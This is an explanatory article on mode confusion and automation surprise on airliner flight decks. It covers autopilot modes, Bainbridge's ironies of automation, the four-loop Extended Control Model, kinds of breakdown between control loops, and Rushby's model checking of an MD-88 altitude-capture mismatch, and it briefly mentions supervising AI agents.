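# Mode confusion and automation surprise on the flight deck: layered control models and their lessons for supervising AI agents

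## What an airliner's automation does and what is left to the pilots

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. On an airliner's flight deck, these surprises often accompany mode confusion, in which the pilots believe one setting is active when another is. Researchers have collected cases since the 1980s, and such surprises still happen. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) lists four fatal accidents between 2009 and 2019 as examples of this and related troubles with automation: Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, Air France Flight 447, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. One way to explain such events is to describe flying as four control loops that run at the same time, the lower ones mostly automated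 and the higher ones mostly handled by people. Similar questions now arise for people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal with little human input.

### The equipment and how pilots instruct it

The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and the autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) sets engine power. Both work towards targets, such as a heading, an altitude, a rate of descent or a speed. The layer above them is the flight management system, a computer that holds the route as a series of waypoints, some with limits on altitude or speed. According to Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, this computer calculates an efficient trajectory through the waypoints and turns it into immediate targets for the autopilot and autothrottle.

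The flight director draws guidance bars on the pilot's main display that show how far to raise or lower the nose and how far to bank to meet the targets. It does not move the controls, but a pilot can do the autopilot's job by hand by following the bars.

Pilots give instructions in two places. On the mode control panel, just below the windscreen, they dial in a single target value and press a button to choose the function that will follow it. On the control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, they type in the route. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain when each is useful. The programmed route suits long stretches with few changes of plan, such as the cruise, because the system works through a sequence of targets without further input. The mode control panel suits the busy airspace near an airport, where a pilot may need a new heading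 or altitude at once. The autothrottle and flight director have their own switches on this panel and take their targets from the same two places.

An automation mode fixes which value the system holds and by what means. This matters because two modes can both bring an aircraft down and still behave quite differently. In Vertical Speed mode the autopilot uses pitch, the angle of the nose, to hold a chosen rate of descent, while thrust looks after the speed. In Flight Level Change mode thrust goes to idle, pitch looks after the speed, and the rate of descent is whatever results. Johnson's account of the Boeing 747-400 includes these modes for a descent:

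| Name on the display | What pitch holds | What thrust does |
|---|---|---|
| VNAV PTH (vertical navigation, path) | The planned descent path | Idles |
| VNAV SPD (vertical navigation, speed) | The descent airspeed | Idles |
| VNAV ALT (vertical navigation, altitude) | The altitude on the panel | Holds speed |
| V/S (vertical speed) | The rate of descent on the panel | Holds the speed on the panel |
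| FLCH SPD (flight level change) | The speed on the panel | Idles |
| ALT (altitude hold) | The altitude on the panel | Holds the speed on the panel |

The names appear on the flight mode annunciator, a strip along the top of the main display with one abbreviation each for thrust, roll and pitch. "SPD, LNAV, VNAV PTH" means that thrust is holding a speed, roll is following the programmed lateral route, and pitch is following the programmed vertical path. Pilots cannot rely on remembering which button they pressed, because the VNAV button can lead to any of the first three rows of the table, depending on where the aircraft is relative to its planned path and its cleared altitude. A modern system may have hundreds of modes, some of them only slightly different, and Johnson points out that the annunciator gives only partial information about which control is tracking which target.

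### Control laws and the stall

On a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A330, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, the computers limit any command that would take the aircraft outside its safe range, including one that would stall the wing. Certain failures switch the aircraft to alternate law, which has fewer of these protections. The Flight Safety Foundation's article on Air France 447 describes such a switch after the system rejected unreliable airspeed data.

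A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, exceeds a critical value. The airflow over the wing then breaks up and the wing loses lift, as AOPA, an American association of pilots and aircraft owners, explains to students. This kind of stall has nothing to do with the engines. Pilots learn a "stall speed" for their aircraft, which can mislead them because a wing can stall at any airspeed, in any attitude and at any power setting, according to the FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness*. Pilots recover by reducing the angle, normally by lowering the nose. A pilot who reacts to a falling aircraft by holding the nose up keeps the wing stalled.

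### Two pilots and one descent

An airliner's captain and first officer divide their work into two roles, pilot flying and pilot monitoring, and either of them can take either role. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the pilot flying as the one who controls the aircraft's path at a given time. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The pilot monitoring usually also handles the radio and runs the checklists. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying is always controlling the airplane, whether the automation is on or off.

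An ordinary descent shows how the automation and the pilots divide the work. Suppose a 747-400 is cruising at 31,000 feet with its route programmed and the autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation on. The thresholds below come from Johnson.

1. The flight management system calculates the top of descent, the point from which the aircraft can come down efficiently and still meet the limits along its route.
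2. An air traffic controller clears the aircraft to descend to 19,000 feet. The pilot monitoring acknowledges by radio.
3. The pilot flying dials 19,000 into the altitude window of the panel, and the pilot monitoring checks the figure. Crews must enter every altitude clearance there. The number reminds them of the clearance and stops the automation from descending below it.
4. At the top of descent the autothrottle reduces thrust to idle and the autopilot lowers the nose to follow the planned path. The annunciator shows VNAV PTH for pitch.
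5. The wind differs from the forecast. If a headwind slows the aircraft to 15 knots below the planned speed, the automation adds thrust. If a tailwind carries it above the path, the autopilot lowers the nose and the speed rises. At 10 knots above plan the message "DRAG REQUIRED" appears, and a pilot has to extend the speed brakes, panels on the wings that the automation cannot move.
6. Close to 19,000 feet the autopilot raises the nose and holds the altitude, while the autothrottle adds power to hold the speed. The annunciator changes to VNAV ALT and SPD. Both pilots should check that it has.

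If the speed brakes are not enough at step 5 and the aircraft strays more than 400 feet from its path, the mode changes to VNAV SPD without the pilots pressing anything. The automation then holds the airspeed but stops following the path or observing any altitude limits on the route. The pilots have to notice the change, work out that they will miss a limit and tell the controller.

On a calm day the crew's only input to the automation in all this is one turn of a knob, but they also operate the flaps and landing gear, run the checklists and brief the approach. They must also keep checking that the automation has the right data and is meeting the clearance, a duty that the division of tasks leaves implicit. Johnson cites a survey from the 1980s in which more than half of the pilots agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. The survey recorded opinions about an early generation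 of such aircraft, but the pilots gave a specific reason, which was that they had to reprogram the flight management system. Johnson also cites research that found automation demands more of the crew during the arrival and approach, when they are already busy.

### The crew and the automation as one system

Engineers long divided such work between people and machines by asking which does each task better. The standard reference is the Fitts list, a 1951 list named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, which gives judgement and improvisation as human strengths and speed, force and tireless repetition as machine strengths. One reading of the list assumes that a machine can take over a particular task without otherwise changing how the whole system performs.

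Erik Hollnagel and David Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of a 1983 paper, argued against treating a human-machine system as a mechanism that can be understood by studying its parts separately. An operator works with some model of the machine, and the machine's design reflects assumptions about its operator. Studying the operator or the machine alone can't show whether the two match. They prefer to study the joint cognitive system, which is the people and machines that control a process together. Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, a review of their later books, quotes a broad definition of "cognitive" that covers any system able to change its behaviour through experience to reach "anti-entropic ends", roughly, to keep things in order.

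They also had practical reasons. Workplaces were growing more complex, and clumsy uses of new technology were causing failures. Psychologists modelled people as processors that respond to whatever information arrives, but operators go looking for information. In the opening essay of the 1993 report with Sarter, Woods also observes that in cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres, the thinking is spread across several people and their tools, and people change how they work when the tools change.

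*Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations* (Harris, 2013) gives an example of cognition distributed across a crew and its instruments. The first officer sees a storm ahead on the weather radar and starts looking for another route. Before the first officer has spoken, the captain notices the activity at the displays and charts, concludes that there is a problem and begins a diversion. Studying only the captain would miss where the warning came from, while the radar studied alone would show only that it worked.

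The boundary of such a system depends on the question being studied. Harris reports that Hollnagel compares the possible boundaries to the skins of an onion, since an analyst can draw one close around the flight deck or far out in the air transport system. For surprises on the flight deck, Woltjer and colleagues include the two pilots, the automation and the aircraft's technical systems.

The approach is holistic, but designers must still break the flight deck into parts and specify how they interact, which Harris comes close to calling a contradiction. Analyzing the pilots and the automation as one unit also does not mean that they share responsibility. The FAA insists that the pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times, and it warns airlines that policies concerned only with the use of automation can misplace that responsibility.

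### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the work that automation leaves to people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some of her examples from aviation. She begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them, but cannot work out how to automate everything. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

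Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. Taking over also requires a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Pilots whose autopilot disconnects in flight do not have that time, and they cannot shut the process down while they think.

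Monitoring is also hard. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled.

None of this shows that pilots would do better without an autopilot, and some of the evidence Bainbridge cites suggests the opposite. In one study, an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit simulation. In another, pilots reported that they planned more with the autopilot on when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, but less when it was in the conditions outside. Bainbridge argues that automation takes over the easy parts of the job, which can make the hard parts harder. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training, procedures and design,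 which tend to treat human variability as a liability even though few of them would work without it.

So the autopilot flies the routine descents, and the pilots fly the rare one it cannot, with less recent practice than they would have had if the autopilot were less reliable. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators can provide some of that training, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. For those, she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

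## Flying as four control loops

When an autopilot disconnects, the pilots take over only part of the flying. They were already doing other parts, such as checking the fuel and deciding where to land. In *Joint Cognitive Systems*, Hollnagel and Woods (2005) separate these parts with their Extended Control Model (ECOM), which describes the work of a joint cognitive system as four control loops running at once: tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting.

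A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a controller, either a person or a machine, compares the situation with a target, acts on the difference and observes the result. Hollnagel (2024) gives the example of the centrifugal governor that James Watt introduced on his steam engines in 1788. It regulated the flow of steam, which an operator had previously done by hand. Likewise, an autopilot holding a heading runs the same loop as a pilot holding it with the stick.

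Some earlier layered models placed control at only one level at a time. Michon's 1985 account of driving, for instance, has planning, manoeuvring and basic control of the car, and control has to switch between these levels at the right moment. In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (2003), Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau set out the four loops for car drivers and objected to this switching because people and machines routinely pursue several goals at once. A driver can hold the lane, overtake another car and monitor the fuel in the same minute. On their account, a driver and car have effective control only if they are in control in all four loops at the same time.

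### Feedback and feedforward

A controller can use feedback or feedforward control. Feedback control reduces a difference between the actual and intended states after it appears. Feedforward control acts on a prediction, before any difference appears. An autopilot uses feedback when it banks to return the aircraft to its heading after a gust. A crew uses feedforward when it starts the descent early because it expects a tailwind on the way down.

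Feedback can correct an error whatever its cause, so it can deal with disturbances that nobody foresaw. But it acts only after the error has appeared, and this delay matters most when the aircraft responds slowly. Feedforward can prevent the error, but a wrong forecast creates a new one. The lowest of the four loops relies almost entirely on feedback and the highest almost entirely on feedforward.

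### The loops on the flight deck

Tracking means moving the controls to hold a value. In Woltjer and colleagues' scheme for airliners, it includes the autopilot's movements of the control surfaces and the pilots' handling of the stick, thrust, flaps and landing gear. It also includes watching the current heading, altitude and speed.

Regulating means choosing the values to hold and carrying out the tasks in the plan. Pilots regulate when they set a heading or speed on the panel, tune a radio frequency or work through a procedure. Most of this is feedback control, with some anticipation, as when a crew works out in advance when to extend the flaps.

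Monitoring means planning the flight and checking the plan against events. The name is a little misleading because much of the work is planning, and because both pilots do it, not just the one designated as pilot monitoring. They review the programmed route and arrival charts together, collect information about fuel and weather, and decide whether an approach can continue. Monitoring combines feedback on how the plan is going with predictions of where the aircraft will be.

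Targeting means setting and revising goals. The crew chooses an airport or runway, decides which goal comes first when two conflict, and considers what would happen if it had to abandon a landing with damaged engines. The crew gets little feedback, since the consequences of choosing an airport may not appear until the aircraft gets there. Hollnagel and colleagues say that drivers check progress towards such goals only loosely, for instance by estimating the distance left. A landmark or a sudden uneasy feeling about where they are can prompt the check.

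Hollnagel and colleagues give the following characteristics of the loops in driving:

| Loop | Form of control | Typical duration | Demand on attention | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Feedforward | Minutes | High | Low |
| Monitoring | Feedback and feedforward | Ten minutes to the whole journey | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | Low |
| Regulating | Feedback and feedforward | One second to one minute | High for uncommon manoeuvres | Medium |
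| Tracking | Feedback | Under one second | None | High |

The figures are for cars, not aircraft. Flying probably has the same contrast between tracking, which needs a correction every moment, and monitoring, which lasts the whole journey. Targeting looks out of order in the table because choosing a destination takes only minutes, although the choice governs the whole trip.

The model does not depend on having exactly four loops. Woltjer and colleagues quote Hollnagel and Woods as saying that assuming several layers is crucial but their specific number is not. They tried versions with three and five layers before settling on four, and later split planning into short-term and long-term. They also renamed monitoring "planning" and targeting "goal setting", to bring the terms closer to pilots' own. *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020)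 uses six levels. It divides targeting into overall goals and the trade-offs between them, and adds a level above for how people understand the kind of situation they are in.

So the layers are a way of sorting the work, and analysts can redraw them to suit their question. The model is also qualitative. It has no equations for calculating when a crew will lose control, although Hollnagel and colleagues suggest adding numerical models of particular functions in the lower loops.

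### A change of runway

Higher loops pass targets down, and lower loops pass observations up. In Woltjer and colleagues' version of the scheme for the Airbus A330, targeting sets a goal for monitoring to plan for, monitoring sets tasks for regulating to carry out, and regulating sets values for tracking to hold. The observations passed up are the completion of actions, the achievement of tasks and the plan's progress towards the goal.

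Suppose an airliner is about 15 minutes from landing, with the autopilot and autothrottle on. The wind shifts, and a controller offers the crew a different runway with a route that is eight nautical miles shorter.

The crew first decides whether to accept the new runway, which is targeting. The pilots consider the wind there, the runway's length and what they would do if they had to abandon the landing. They accept, and landing there becomes the goal they now have to plan for.

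Planning the new approach belongs to the monitoring loop. One pilot selects the approach in the flight management system, and both compare it with the chart. An aircraft on a typical three-degree path descends about 320 feet for each nautical mile, so with eight fewer miles to fly, the aircraft is now roughly 2,500 feet too high. This is feedforward control, because the pilots can work out the problem before the aircraft has strayed from any target they have set. They plan to use the speed brakes to descend faster, and they agree who will do what.

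In the regulating loop, the pilots turn the plan into settings. They dial in a lower altitude and a new speed, and enter the lowest height they may descend to without seeing the runway. They tune the frequency of the instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams guide aircraft to the new runway. The autopilot and autothrottle then track the new values, and a pilot moves the speed brake lever.

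Now suppose the aircraft is descending so steeply that, even with the engines at idle, it does not slow down as planned. In the tracking loop this is only a speed above its target, but in the regulating loop it means the pilots cannot extend the flaps on time. They check this delay against their plan and conclude that they will reach the runway too high and too fast. They then revise the goal, perhaps by asking the controller for the original runway. Asking for a longer route to the new runway would have changed only the plan.

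As information moves up through the loops, a reading becomes a judgement about a task, then about the plan, then about the goal, and some of the information can get lost at each step. Hollnagel makes a similar point about large organisations, where reports from the people doing the work reach senior managers late, after several rounds of filtering and interpretation. A flight deck has fewer steps and much shorter delays, but the abbreviations on the mode annunciator are also a summary, and the pilots have to work out what they mean for the plan.

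Disturbances can enter at any level and spread. The new runway entered at the top and changed everything below it. An engine failure would first change how the aircraft flies, and could lead the crew to choose another airport. Instructions from air traffic control also enter at different levels. Woltjer and colleagues place a clearance to land at the monitoring level and an instruction to turn immediately to a heading at the regulating level.

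### Who runs which loop

Roughly speaking, machines run the lower loops and people run the higher ones on an airliner in cruise. The driving table also shows less automation in the higher loops. But a flight management system does planning that belongs to the monitoring loop when it works out the top of descent, and pilots do tracking when they steer by hand. When pilots follow the flight director's bars, the usual order is reversed, because the machine regulates and the human tracks.

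Lundberg and Johansson point out that the model lets an analyst assign a function at any level to a person or a machine. They also describe a more extreme case, in which a machine in effect controls the pilot. When a ground proximity warning system sounds "pull up", the pilot has practically no alternative but to obey.

People and machines can also share a single loop, as when a pilot steers by hand while the autothrottle controls speed. The division can change within seconds, and deciding on it is part of the crew's work. Woltjer and colleagues treat allocating functions to the crew or the autopilot as part of monitoring, and allocating particular tracking tasks as part of regulating. A crew that accepts a late runway change may disconnect the autopilot to turn sooner and reconnect it once the aircraft is lined up. An analyst describing such a flight has to say who or what was running each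 part of each loop at a given moment, and whether both pilots knew it.

Targeting is the exception, at least in normal operations. Woltjer and colleagues' examples of it are choices and predictions, such as where to land or how the weather will affect the plan. The computer can supply information for these, but the crew makes them.

### Five kinds of breakdown between loops

For the loops to work together, the higher loop has to pass down the right target, and the lower loop has to be controlling the quantity that target is meant for. The lower loop also needs accurate data. A person and a machine must not push the same quantity in opposite directions, and when one hands work to the other, the recipient needs enough information to continue.

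If each condition can fail, there are five kinds of breakdown. The list applies ECOM to surprises on the flight deck and is not a published taxonomy. The examples are invented, and most continue the runway change scenario.

1. A higher loop passes down a wrong target. The new runway has a parallel neighbour, and a pilot tunes the neighbour's ILS frequency by mistake. The autopilot follows that beam accurately, so the tracking loop has no error to correct. The pilots can find the mistake only by checking the setting against the chart or by seeing that they are lined up with the wrong runway.
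2. A lower loop changes what it controls and the crew does not notice. The aircraft strays too far from its programmed path and the mode changes from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD, as can happen on the 747-400. The pilots are busy with the new approach and still expect the aircraft to return to the path.
3. A lower loop acts on false data and reports nothing wrong. A faulty sensor reads 20 knots too high, and the autothrottle reduces thrust until the reading matches the selected speed. If the pilot's display uses the same sensor, it shows the selected speed while the aircraft flies 20 knots slower. To discover this, the crew needs a second source of data, or has to notice that the pitch and thrust do not fit the speed shown.
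4. Human and machine act against each other on one variable. A pilot extends the speed brakes to slow down, but the panel still holds the old speed. The autothrottle adds power to maintain it. The speed hardly changes, and the pilot may conclude that the brakes are not working well.
5. A lower loop hands its work back without saying why. The autopilot disconnects during the turn towards the new runway. An alarm tells the pilots that they now have to steer, but they do not know whether a sensor has failed, the aircraft has reached a limit or someone has touched a switch. They need the reason in order to decide whether to continue the approach.

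One event can involve more than one of these. For example, false data may lead the autopilot to disconnect, leaving the crew with both a bad instrument and an unexplained handover. The classification does not depend on whether the sender is human. A false "pull up" warning is a wrong target, even though a machine issued it and a pilot has to follow it.

The unexplained handover is hard to eliminate. Hollnagel cites the law of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It implies that a controller loses control when something happens that it cannot recognise or cannot respond to. No designer can foresee every condition in which an autopilot will fly, so the autopilot will have to leave some conditions to the pilots. A designer can still improve what the pilots learn when the autopilot hands over. This matters because steering an aircraft that suddenly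 handles differently takes attention that the same two people also need for the plan and the goal.

Conflicts over one variable become more likely as designers add equipment. Lundberg and Johansson note that older theories tended to assume a single automated system, with either the human or the machine acting on the process. Many operators now work with several automated systems that do not always communicate, and the operators can act on the process at the same time as those systems.

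Andersson (2014), in *Representing human-automation challenges*, classifies automation problems differently, for control rooms in the process industry. The categories include clumsy automation, miscalibrated trust, brittleness, configuration error and mode confusion. Andersson treats these problems as gaps between the process, its control system and the operator. Such categories can cut across the five breakdowns. For example, an operator who trusts the automation too much could miss a wrong target, a change of mode or a false reading.

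### Cases that would not fit

The list would be of little use if every accident could be made to fit it. It does not cover faults within a single loop, such as when a pilot has the right target and good information but misjudges the last few feet of a landing. A counterexample would be a fault in what one loop passes to another that matches none of the five descriptions.

Suppose the pilots agree that they must descend sooner for the new runway, but neither sets a lower altitude. The monitoring loop has produced a sound plan but passed nothing to the loops below it. Information can also fail to reach a higher loop, as when a pilot sees that the speed is too high but never considers what this means for the approach. Woltjer and colleagues describe both kinds of failure among their simulator crews.

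Distinguishing a missing target from a wrong one is useful because they are caught in different ways. An autopilot given a wrong frequency will follow it precisely, and checking the entry against the chart helps catch the mistake. If the autopilot is given no new altitude, it will continue as before, and someone has to remember that there should be an entry, since there is none to check. The list therefore has a gap because it leaves out missing messages.

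Bainbridge's point that automatic control can hide a developing fault suggests another kind of breakdown. Suppose an engine slowly loses power and the autopilot compensates for the growing sideways pull. The target is right, the data are accurate, the mode has not changed and nobody is working against the autopilot. The pilots see a steady heading but not how much correction it takes to hold it. If the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the pilots have to take over without an explanation, but the breakdown began earlier, while the heading display was still correct.

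The list as worded also excludes two pilots moving their sticks in opposite directions and two automated systems working against each other. Widening the description to any two controllers seems harmless here, since the mechanism is the same.

A case is harder to classify when a pilot enters the intended number and reads the mode display correctly but is still surprised, having misremembered what that mode does. One analyst might call the number a wrong target for that mode, while another might say that the links worked and the pilot's understanding was at fault. Both readings fit the model, so anyone who counts breakdowns across accidents needs to set a rule for such cases beforehand.

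## Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

A pilot can read the mode display correctly, misremember what that mode does, and still be surprised. Writers on aviation disagree about what to call this. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a definition of mode confusion broad enough to include it. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, treat "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" as two names for one class of problem. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, count mode confusion as one kind of automation surprise.

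The three terms are more useful if each has its own meaning. A mode error is an action that would be right in one automation mode but is taken in another. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in, and an automation surprise is an event that contradicts the operator's expectations of the automation. By these definitions, a pilot who knows which mode is active but misremembers what it does experiences an automation surprise without mode confusion.

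### An action, a belief and an event

Suppose a pilot wants to descend at an angle of 2.5 degrees but dials in the digits while the panel is set for a rate of descent. The other pilot reads the mode aloud from the display, and they correct the setting before the aircraft responds. The pilot has made a mode error, but the automation has not done anything unexpected.

Automation can surprise pilots who are not confused about its mode, as in one of the pilot reports that Sarter and Woods collected. A crew had the autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation on and expected the descent to begin at the point shown on the display, but the aircraft passed that point and stayed level. The crew eventually worked out that the computer still held their planned cruise altitude of 31,000 feet, although a controller had told them to level off at 29,000. By then the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots.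 The crew knew which mode was active, but the computer was using an outdated cruise altitude. An autopilot that disconnects after a sensor failure can also surprise pilots who knew which mode it was in.

Mode confusion can also go unnoticed. A crew may believe the aircraft is following its programmed path when the mode has changed to one that only holds a speed. If the aircraft happens to meet the remaining altitude limits, the crew never learns of the mistake. Incident reports therefore cannot show how common mode confusion is, because people report only the cases they notice.

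The crash of Air Inter Flight 148 is the standard example of a fatal mode error. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, hit Mont Sainte-Odile near Strasbourg on January 20, 1992. Its pilots used the same panel window to enter either a descent angle or a descent rate, depending on the mode. Sarter and Woods point out that 2.5 degrees and 2,500 feet per minute look almost the same on such a display, although they sound quite different when spoken aloud. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft on a 2.5-degree path descends about 660 feet per minute, so a pilot who gets 2,500 instead is descending almost four times as fast as intended.

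According to Rosenkrans, the accident report attributed the abnormally fast descent to a command the crew gave unintentionally, believing the autopilot was in a different vertical mode. That would be mode confusion leading to a mode error. The autopilot accurately followed a wrong target, which is one of the five kinds of breakdown between loops. But investigators can only infer what pilots believed, and a wrong number entered in the right mode would have produced the same descent, so mode error is only the probable explanation.

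### Modes that change without a command

Psychologists first studied mode errors on simple devices, such as word processors, that changed mode only when the user did something. A user who did nothing therefore could not make a mode error. An airliner's automation can also change mode without a direct command from the operator, which is called an indirect mode change.

Some indirect changes happen when the aircraft reaches a target, as when the autopilot switches from climbing to holding an altitude. Others protect the aircraft. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can select a vertical speed so high that the airspeed leaves its safe range, and the automation switches to a mode that protects the airspeed. The rate of climb or descent may then change sharply although nobody has touched the controls. In Sarter and Woods's survey, pilots submitted 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes, most of them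 about this one.

An indirect change can also be a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason. Sarter and Woods give the example of another A320, which crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle and the automation lowers the nose to maintain speed, ignoring any altitude limits in the programmed route. A pilot could select this mode by choosing a lower altitude and pulling a knob, but if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its selected altitude, choosing a lower one was enough to activate it. In their interpretation, the pilot did not realise that the aircraft was so close to the previously selected altitude, and so did not expect a mode change or look for one. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

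Turbulence or an accidental touch can also change the mode. In a 2007 report that Rosenkrans quotes, the captain of a Boeing 737-700 described turning to an assigned heading when turbulence from an aircraft ahead disengaged the mode that was following it. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft had turned about 70 degrees too far by the time the controller intervened. On another flight, the first officer disengaged the altitude hold while cleaning the panel with a wet wipe. Continuous light turbulence hid the slow climb that followed, and the crew noticed it only when an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude.

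An indirect change may make a previously correct setting wrong, so a pilot can make an error by doing nothing. The pilot has to notice the change without having taken any action that would prompt a check. The 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214 is a later example. Sarter and Woods call the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next "mode awareness". In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew's understanding of the automation has gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

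### Mode confusion as a mismatch between two machines

Those conditions tell a designer where to look for problems, but not whether a particular autopilot can mislead a pilot. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, shows how a computer can check this.

Rushby describes both the automation and the pilot's understanding of it as state machines. A state machine is a set of states with rules that give the next state for each input. The inputs here include the pilot's button presses and events in flight, such as coming close to a selected altitude. Let s be the state of the automation and m the state of the pilot's model. If the functions f and g give their next states, then after the nth input xₙ:

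sₙ = f(sₙ₋₁, xₙ) and mₙ = g(mₙ₋₁, xₙ)

A matching rule specifies which pairs of states agree. Mode confusion is possible if the two machines start in states that agree and some sequence of inputs takes them to states that do not agree.

The rule requires only that the states agree; they do not have to be identical. A driver can operate an automatic gearbox without knowing which gear it is in. Likewise, a pilot's model can leave out details of the automation, as long as the omissions don't lead the pilot to expect the wrong thing.

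Checking every sequence by hand is impractical for all but the smallest systems. In model checking, a program explores all the states that a system can reach and looks for any that break a given rule. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of inputs that led there. The program uses a few lines of code in place of a pilot, which is less realistic than putting test pilots in a simulator, but test pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

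### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

Rushby applied the method to a case Everett Palmer had described from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of two related airliners, the DC-9 and MD-88. The case is one of five in which a crew deviated from its altitude.

On the MD-88, a pilot sets an altitude and arms a function called altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing there. The pitch mode separately determines how it climbs. In VERT SPD it climbs at a chosen rate, and in IAS (indicated airspeed) it climbs at whatever rate keeps the chosen airspeed. With capture armed, the pilot can switch between these modes and the aircraft will still stop climbing at the selected altitude. Close to that altitude, the autopilot enters a third pitch mode, ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. The autopilot also disarms the capture function,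 since ALT CAP now controls the level-off.

The crew had just abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000.

1. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed altitude capture, and selected VERT SPD at about 2,000 feet per minute.
2. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain pressed the IAS button. The pitch mode changed to IAS and capture remained armed.
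3. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP by itself. The part of the display that had shown the armed capture went blank.
4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This changed the pitch mode from ALT CAP to VERT SPD.
5. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a voice warning sounding.

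All three occurred on this flight. Turning the wheel was a mode error because it cancelled the level-off, whereas a moment earlier it would have changed only the rate of climb. The captain then showed mode confusion by believing that the autopilot was still set to level off at 5,000 feet. The automation surprise came when the aircraft kept climbing. Even then the captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed correctly and the autopilot had later disarmed it.

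Nobody can read a display and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second, so the captain almost certainly decided to turn the wheel while IAS was still active. Closer attention to the display therefore could not have prevented the error. But the aircraft took roughly another 15 seconds to reach 5,000 feet, and the blank space was visible all that time, so the captain might still have prevented the result by noticing that something was missing.

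Rushby's version of the autopilot needs only two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The pilot's model has one, whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. Arming capture makes this variable true, and it stays true until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels the capture. The real autopilot will stop the aircraft if capture is armed or the pitch mode is ALT CAP. The two models match as long as the pilot's variable is true exactly when either condition holds.

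The program found a mismatch in 0.24 seconds, after three inputs:

| Input | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | No | Yes |

In the third row, the pilot's model already omits something important, but its prediction is still correct. If the pilot touches nothing, the aircraft levels off as expected and the omission stays hidden. A pilot could fly with this model for years and predict almost every climb correctly.

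### Repairing the design

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by reading a formal description of the autopilot and looking for indirect mode changes. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its new altitude. A pilot who changed the pitch mode during the level-off would then change only how the aircraft reached that altitude.

Rushby made that change and ran the program again, and it found a different mismatch. If the pilot pressed altitude hold partway through a climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, while in the pilot's model it stayed armed. Rushby made altitude hold suspend the capture instead of cancelling it. The program then found a third mismatch. Pressing the capture button a second time normally cancels the capture, but during ALT CAP the aircraft would still level off. Rushby made the button do nothing in ALT CAP. The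 program then searched every reachable state and found no mismatch.

The last repair is less complete than that result suggests. Rushby's rule stops the button from changing either the autopilot or the pilot's model during ALT CAP. The two agree only if the pilot knows that the button has no effect at that moment, but the pilot's model was supposed to work without any knowledge of ALT CAP. A pilot who pressed the button to cancel the level-off could still be surprised.

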